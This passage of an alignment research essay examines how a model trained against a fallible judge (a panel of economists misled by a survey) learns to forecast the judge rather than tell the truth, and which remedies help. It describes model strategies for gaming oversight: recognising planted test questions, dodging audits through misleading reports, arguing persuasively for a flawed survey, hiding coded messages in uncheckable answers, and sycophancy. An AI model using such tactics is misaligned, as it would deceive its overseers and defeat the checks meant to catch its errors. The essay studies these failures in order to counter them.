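Studies of people have had mixed results. Lehmann reviews two that scored people against a stand-in for the truth built from other people's reports. In one, this scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In the other, people predicted the box-office takings of Australian films and were much more accurate on questions scored against actual takings than on those scored against the stand-in. The stand-in has to be unbiased, as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains, so it can't be built from the reports of a panel that trusts a flawed survey.

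Letting the panel say that it cannot tell, with no reward or penalty for the model, should remove some persistent errors. If the panel abstains in half of the cases where the survey would have misled it, the best report for a claim that the model gives a 0.1 probability of being true falls from 0.635 to 0.5.

Abstention can also bias the model's reports. Suppose the panel never rules wrongly, but it can only prove that jobs were lost and abstains when it finds no proof. Every ruling is then "true", so the best report is 1 whatever probability the model assigns to the claim. If the panel instead rules correctly on 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones and abstains on the rest, the best report is 0.31 for a claim that the model gives a 0.1 probability of being true.

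The harder problem is that a panel abstains only when it has doubts, and it may not doubt a survey it favours. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns from internal activations which of a weak teacher's labels to trust, instead of leaving that choice to the judge. A developer building such a filter for the panel would probably need some claims on which the panel's errors are already known.

Christiano has proposed a stricter form of abstention. The judge compares two of the model's answers and rewards one only when confident that it is better. A mistake then does harm only if the model gave a good answer and the judge confidently preferred a worse one.

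Christiano adds that a wrong label favours forecasting only if the model understands the mistake. In his example, someone counting the chairs in a room misses a hidden one, and people who study the video later miss it too. If the model hasn't detected the chair either, the label gives it no reason to prefer forecasting to honesty. If it has detected the chair, people may be able to question it until it explains what they missed. The proposal therefore targets errors the model can predict. It works on the minimum-wage question only if the economists take the model's criticism of their survey seriously. A model could also invent a convincing criticism of a sound survey, and Christiano accepts that the procedure wouldn't penalise this.

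Evans and colleagues suggest marking many verdicts as provisional and re-examining them continuously. If a penalised statement later proves true, evaluators could remove or reverse the penalty, so that one mistaken verdict doesn't permanently deter AI systems from making a true claim.

Suppose the minimum-wage question needs a true-or-false answer worth one point, and a later review corrects each of the panel's errors with probability c. Before any review, "true" earns the point 63.5% of the time and "false" 36.5%. If the review only reverses undeserved penalties, "false" has the higher expected score once c exceeds about 50%. If it also withdraws undeserved rewards, that threshold falls to about 25%, so a developer should correct both kinds of error.

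The reversal has to come while the developer is still training the model, or a successor, on the same questions. The model's best strategy is then to predict the last review. As with Hanson's chain of historians, nobody checks that review against an outcome.

### Changes to the evidence

Evans and colleagues would also let the AI system and the people behind it present evidence for a disputed statement. This gives the judge information it lacked, and evidence that exposes a persistent error can remove it. Suppose the model shows the panel the survey's flaw, and this has an 80% chance of correcting a panel that the survey would have misled. The chance of passing a false claim falls from 0.6 to 0.12, and the best report falls from 0.635 to about 0.20. Its expected loss falls from 0.232 to 0.162, so the model does better by revealing the flaw.

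Unfortunately, the model might reduce its expected loss even further by defending the survey. If its arguments led the panel to pass 95% of false claims, its best report would be 0.95 and its expected loss only about 0.05. A developer could instead give the panel an automatic record of everything the model consulted. This would make it harder for the model to choose which evidence the panel sees, but the record might be too long to read and would leave out what the model learned in earlier training.

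Rare but very thorough audits reduce persistent errors more directly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a similar arrangement, in which students mark each other's essays and teaching assistants can check only some of the marks. When a mark isn't checked, a scheme can reward students for agreeing with each other or give them a fixed reward. Students rewarded for agreement can coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length. With a fixed reward, honest marking can be each student's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that the fixed-reward scheme needs fewer checks to achieve this than the agreement-based schemes they examined need for a weaker guarantee.

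The same choice matters for the panel. Suppose an audit always finds the truth and the developer audits a random 5% of questions. The best report for the minimum-wage claim is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.635, or about 0.61, if the ordinary panel rules on the other questions, but 0.1 if those questions earn a fixed reward. In principle, then, using the panel's verdicts to score the unaudited questions is worse than not using them at all. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a way to compare such schemes, based on the share of tasks that a scheme with access to the right answers would have to check to do equally well.

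Rare audits give a weak incentive, however. With 5% of answers audited, reporting 0.635 instead of 0.1 lowers the model's average reward by only 0.014 per question. Multiplying the audited rewards by 20 would restore the average penalty, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine. When 2% of answers were audited with a fine of 50, an AI judge preferred the trained model to a baseline 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without audits. Rare severe audits worked less well partly because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update.

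The model must not be able to avoid an audit by choosing its answer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers models that report how important various factors were. If auditors concentrate on the factors that the model calls important, it can avoid an audit by calling none of them important. The remedy is to set a minimum chance of an audit, regardless of the report. Likewise, if the panel audited only surprising claims, the model would have a reason to repeat the consensus. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a cheap auditor that sends suspicious answers to an expensive judge. The judge also reviews a random share of the other answers, so the auditor can't hide errors by not sending them on.

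Even a perfect audit rule rewards forecasting the auditors, who may be economists who trust the same survey.

Another option is to plant questions that would fool the judge but whose answers the designers know. The designers could simulate a labour market, set the effect of a wage rise themselves, and generate the misleading survey results. They would then reward the true answer instead of the panel's verdict. In the earlier set of 1,000 questions, the truthful policy matched 950 verdicts and the later-judge policy matched all 1,000. Each planted question adds a point for the truthful policy only, so the truthful policy scores higher once there are more than 50 of them.

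This fails if the model can recognise the planted questions, because it can then answer those truthfully and predict the panel's judgement on the rest. Simulated data may be easy to recognise. When entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize suggested training in simulation, the Center replied that a wide range of very realistic simulations would be too hard to build, and that honesty learned in simulations might not transfer to the real world.

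Designers can also plant only the errors they know about. The model might learn to simulate a judge who avoids those errors and makes all the others, as with the better-informed labellers in the SmartVault. Success on planted cases may therefore be misleading. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests ways of extracting secrets from models built to keep them, and warns that secrets that arise naturally may be spread more widely through a network and harder to find.

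### Checks on the judge

A developer could also measure the judge's errors on questions whose outcomes become known. In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden proposes using forecasts of events one to twelve months away as a "lab" for longer-range ones. Researchers would test which ways of working with AI lead people to accurate forecasts, and which kinds of argument do well in practice.

Some of these studies would aim for the best possible forecasts. In others, a red team (people playing the attacker) would make the AI as subtly misleading as they could, to see whether the people it advised noticed. If people ended up with terrible forecasts, Finnveden would assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about the long term.

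The panel could take part by ruling on claims a few months before the outcomes are known. If it passes 60% of false claims, a sample of about 90 false claims would usually be enough to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. The developer could then correct the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this for any proper scoring rule. Let S(r, 1) be the score for reporting r when the claim is true, and S(r, 0) the score when it is false. After a verdict of "true", the model receives

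[(1 − f)S(r, 1) − mS(r, 0)] / (1 − m − f),

and after a verdict of "false" it receives

[(1 − m)S(r, 0) − fS(r, 1)] / (1 − m − f).

As long as m + f is below 1, the panel's errors cancel on average, and r has the same expected score as against the truth. In the survey example, reporting 0.1 has a corrected Brier loss of 0.92 after "true" and −1.36 after "false". The expected loss is 0.09, the same as with a judge who makes no errors, and no other report has a lower expected loss. The reward is noisier, though, because the gap between the two losses is almost three times as large as it is without the correction.

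The correction assumes that error rates are the same for every question. Suppose again that the panel relies on the survey for only one claim in ten, so its average rates are m = 0.05 and f = 0.105. Correcting with these averages barely changes the best report on the survey claims, from 0.635 to 0.63. On the other claims, the best report falls from 0.14 to 0.04, which is slightly further from the honest 0.1 than before. A model that knows which claims depend on the survey can still gain from knowing more about the panel's errors than the developer does.

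Liu and Chen's method can also estimate error rates without any outcomes, from how often two or three people give the same answer. It requires knowing whether more than half of the claims are true, and people must make their errors independently. Economists who trust the same survey make the same errors when it is wrong, so the method would underestimate their error rates.

Whether these measurements carry over to questions that never resolve depends on what causes the errors. Judges who are swayed by confident writing, for example, are probably swayed by it whether the question is about an election or a minimum wage. Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as how well arguments from analogy tend to do, because he expects them to generalise more sensibly than a very long prompt that works for unknown reasons. Bad results may carry over better than good ones. If misleading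 arguments fool a panel about next month's employment figures, they will probably fool it on harder questions too. But a panel that does well on the figures may still misjudge what caused them.

Errors that come from a field's methods are harder to measure in this way. Payroll records could expose the survey's flaw within months, but they could not expose errors in estimating what would have happened without the wage rise. A closer test would use questions about policies whose effects a randomised trial will soon measure, because these also depend on what would have happened without the policy. But nobody can run such a trial of a national minimum wage, and the panel may make different errors with the evidence it has to use instead. A model can also usually distinguish questions that an outcome will settle from those that it won't, so it could answer the first kind truthfully and predict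 the panel's judgement on the rest.

Finnveden also discusses "past-casting", in which a model trained only on text from before a certain date forecasts what came next. A model trained on nothing written after 1982 could answer the question about ulcers, and the developer could compare its answer with both the medical opinion of 1992 and what is known today. This would let developers test deferred evaluation without the wait. Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult, because old web pages are hard to date and may contain later edits. Going back a century or more would require mostly synthetic text, and the models generating it would themselves have been trained on modern text.

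### Changes to training

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and try to make honesty easier to learn than forecasting. In another of Christiano's proposals, the model has two parts that answer questions using a shared picture of the world, one honestly and the other by predicting what people would say. He supposes that the honest part takes 10,000 bits to specify and the predicting part only 1,000, because the picture of the world already includes people. Training biased towards simple solutions would then favour prediction.

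Christiano's remedy is to learn both parts together and require them to agree on a set of reliably labelled questions. Few models of human behaviour would produce that agreement by chance, so the requirement provides much of the information about how people use language. In his example, this saves 10,000 bits, enough to offset the bits needed to specify the honest part. He thinks the remedy can at best remove the preference for prediction without creating one for honesty.

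To favour honesty, Christiano adds labels from a more careful process that catches some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. In deferred evaluation, the ordinary labellers would be today's economists and the careful process would be the panel of 2037. The new labels count against the present-judge policy. To exclude the later-judge policy, he has to assume that the careful process is more complicated to simulate, for instance because it uses AI systems as large as the model itself. His proposal also includes the rule about rewarding only confident comparisons, which keeps wrong labels out. He called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the details would hold up. With enough data, even a small number of persistent errors would outweigh any preference for the honest part.

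Entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prize proposed several ways to discourage human simulators. One was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal activity, even when the video looks the same. A simulator could satisfy this by using that activity as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible. Another was to penalise a reporter if a second model could use it to predict what people believe, but a simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its own workings. A third was to reward answers that help another AI, but a reporter could hide coded messages in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

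A more complicated proposal is to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers across a series of similar cases. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two camera frames. What happens in the room hardly changes from the last visible attempt to the first invisible one, so an honest reporter's answers should hardly change either, while a simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, and then honest answers would change suddenly too.

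The proposal closest to deferred evaluation trains a model on verdicts from a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The centre objects that the model could learn to simulate a judge slightly better than any in the series. Labelling each verdict with the judge's quality makes it harder for one simulated judge to fit all the data. But the model could still learn which verdicts go with each label, and it might behave badly when given a label that no real judge had.

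*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested labels of this kind on a small model that had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave more reward for wrongly agreeing with the user. When the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description that did not appear in training, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. In six of nine training runs the model learned to follow the labels, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. In a second experiment, the labels raised the even-handedness score of a model trained on politically slanted text from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the original model's 82.0%.

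These results don't resolve the centre's objection. Evaluators in the less suggestible half of the training range rewarded honest answers most, so a model that only predicted what the described evaluator would reward would also answer a strict evaluator honestly. If asked to answer for a perfect panel of economists, such a model might predict the judgement of the best panel it has learned about, which still trusts the survey.

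Some methods use no judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label its own training data by searching for labels that fit together well. On a task where such models are far better than people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while people scored about 60%. It did no better than guessing when the developers wanted labels based on a criterion the model had no reason to use, such as whether a poem mentions the sun.

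People's opinions may also be more prominent in a model than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions with known answers. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Combining methods helped only sometimes.

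This is discouraging for the minimum-wage question, because almost everything a model has read about it contains economists' opinions. It also casts doubt on using short-range questions to make a model honest about long-range ones. A truth detector trained only on questions about which of two numbers is larger could spot malicious computer commands well in a large model, but much less well in a smaller one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the right answers to check against.

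The table summarises the changes.

| Change | Effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities instead of rulings | Removes the distortion from forced answers | The panel's errors remain |
| Abstention | Removes errors the panel suspects | Confident errors; rulings that favour one side |
| Rewarding only confident comparisons | Removes errors the model can explain to the panel | Confident errors; invented explanations |
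| Provisional verdicts | Reverses errors that a later review finds | Errors that nobody corrects |
| Showing the panel the model's evidence | Supplies missing information | Selective or misleading arguments |
| Random audits, with a fixed reward otherwise | Replaces the panel's errors with the auditors' | Weak incentive; errors the auditors share |
| Planted questions | Penalises forecasting of known errors | Unknown errors; recognisable questions |
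| Measuring errors and correcting the score | Cancels average error rates | Errors the model can predict better than the developer |
| Christiano's three-step proposal | Makes honesty easier to learn | Unproven assumptions; persistent errors |
| Penalties on human simulators | Makes forecasting harder to learn | Disguised simulators |
| Labels describing the judge's quality | Separates weak judges' errors from the intended answer | A simulated ideal judge with the same blind spots |
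| Training without a judge | Removes the reward for matching the panel | Opinions that the model finds more noticeable than the truth |
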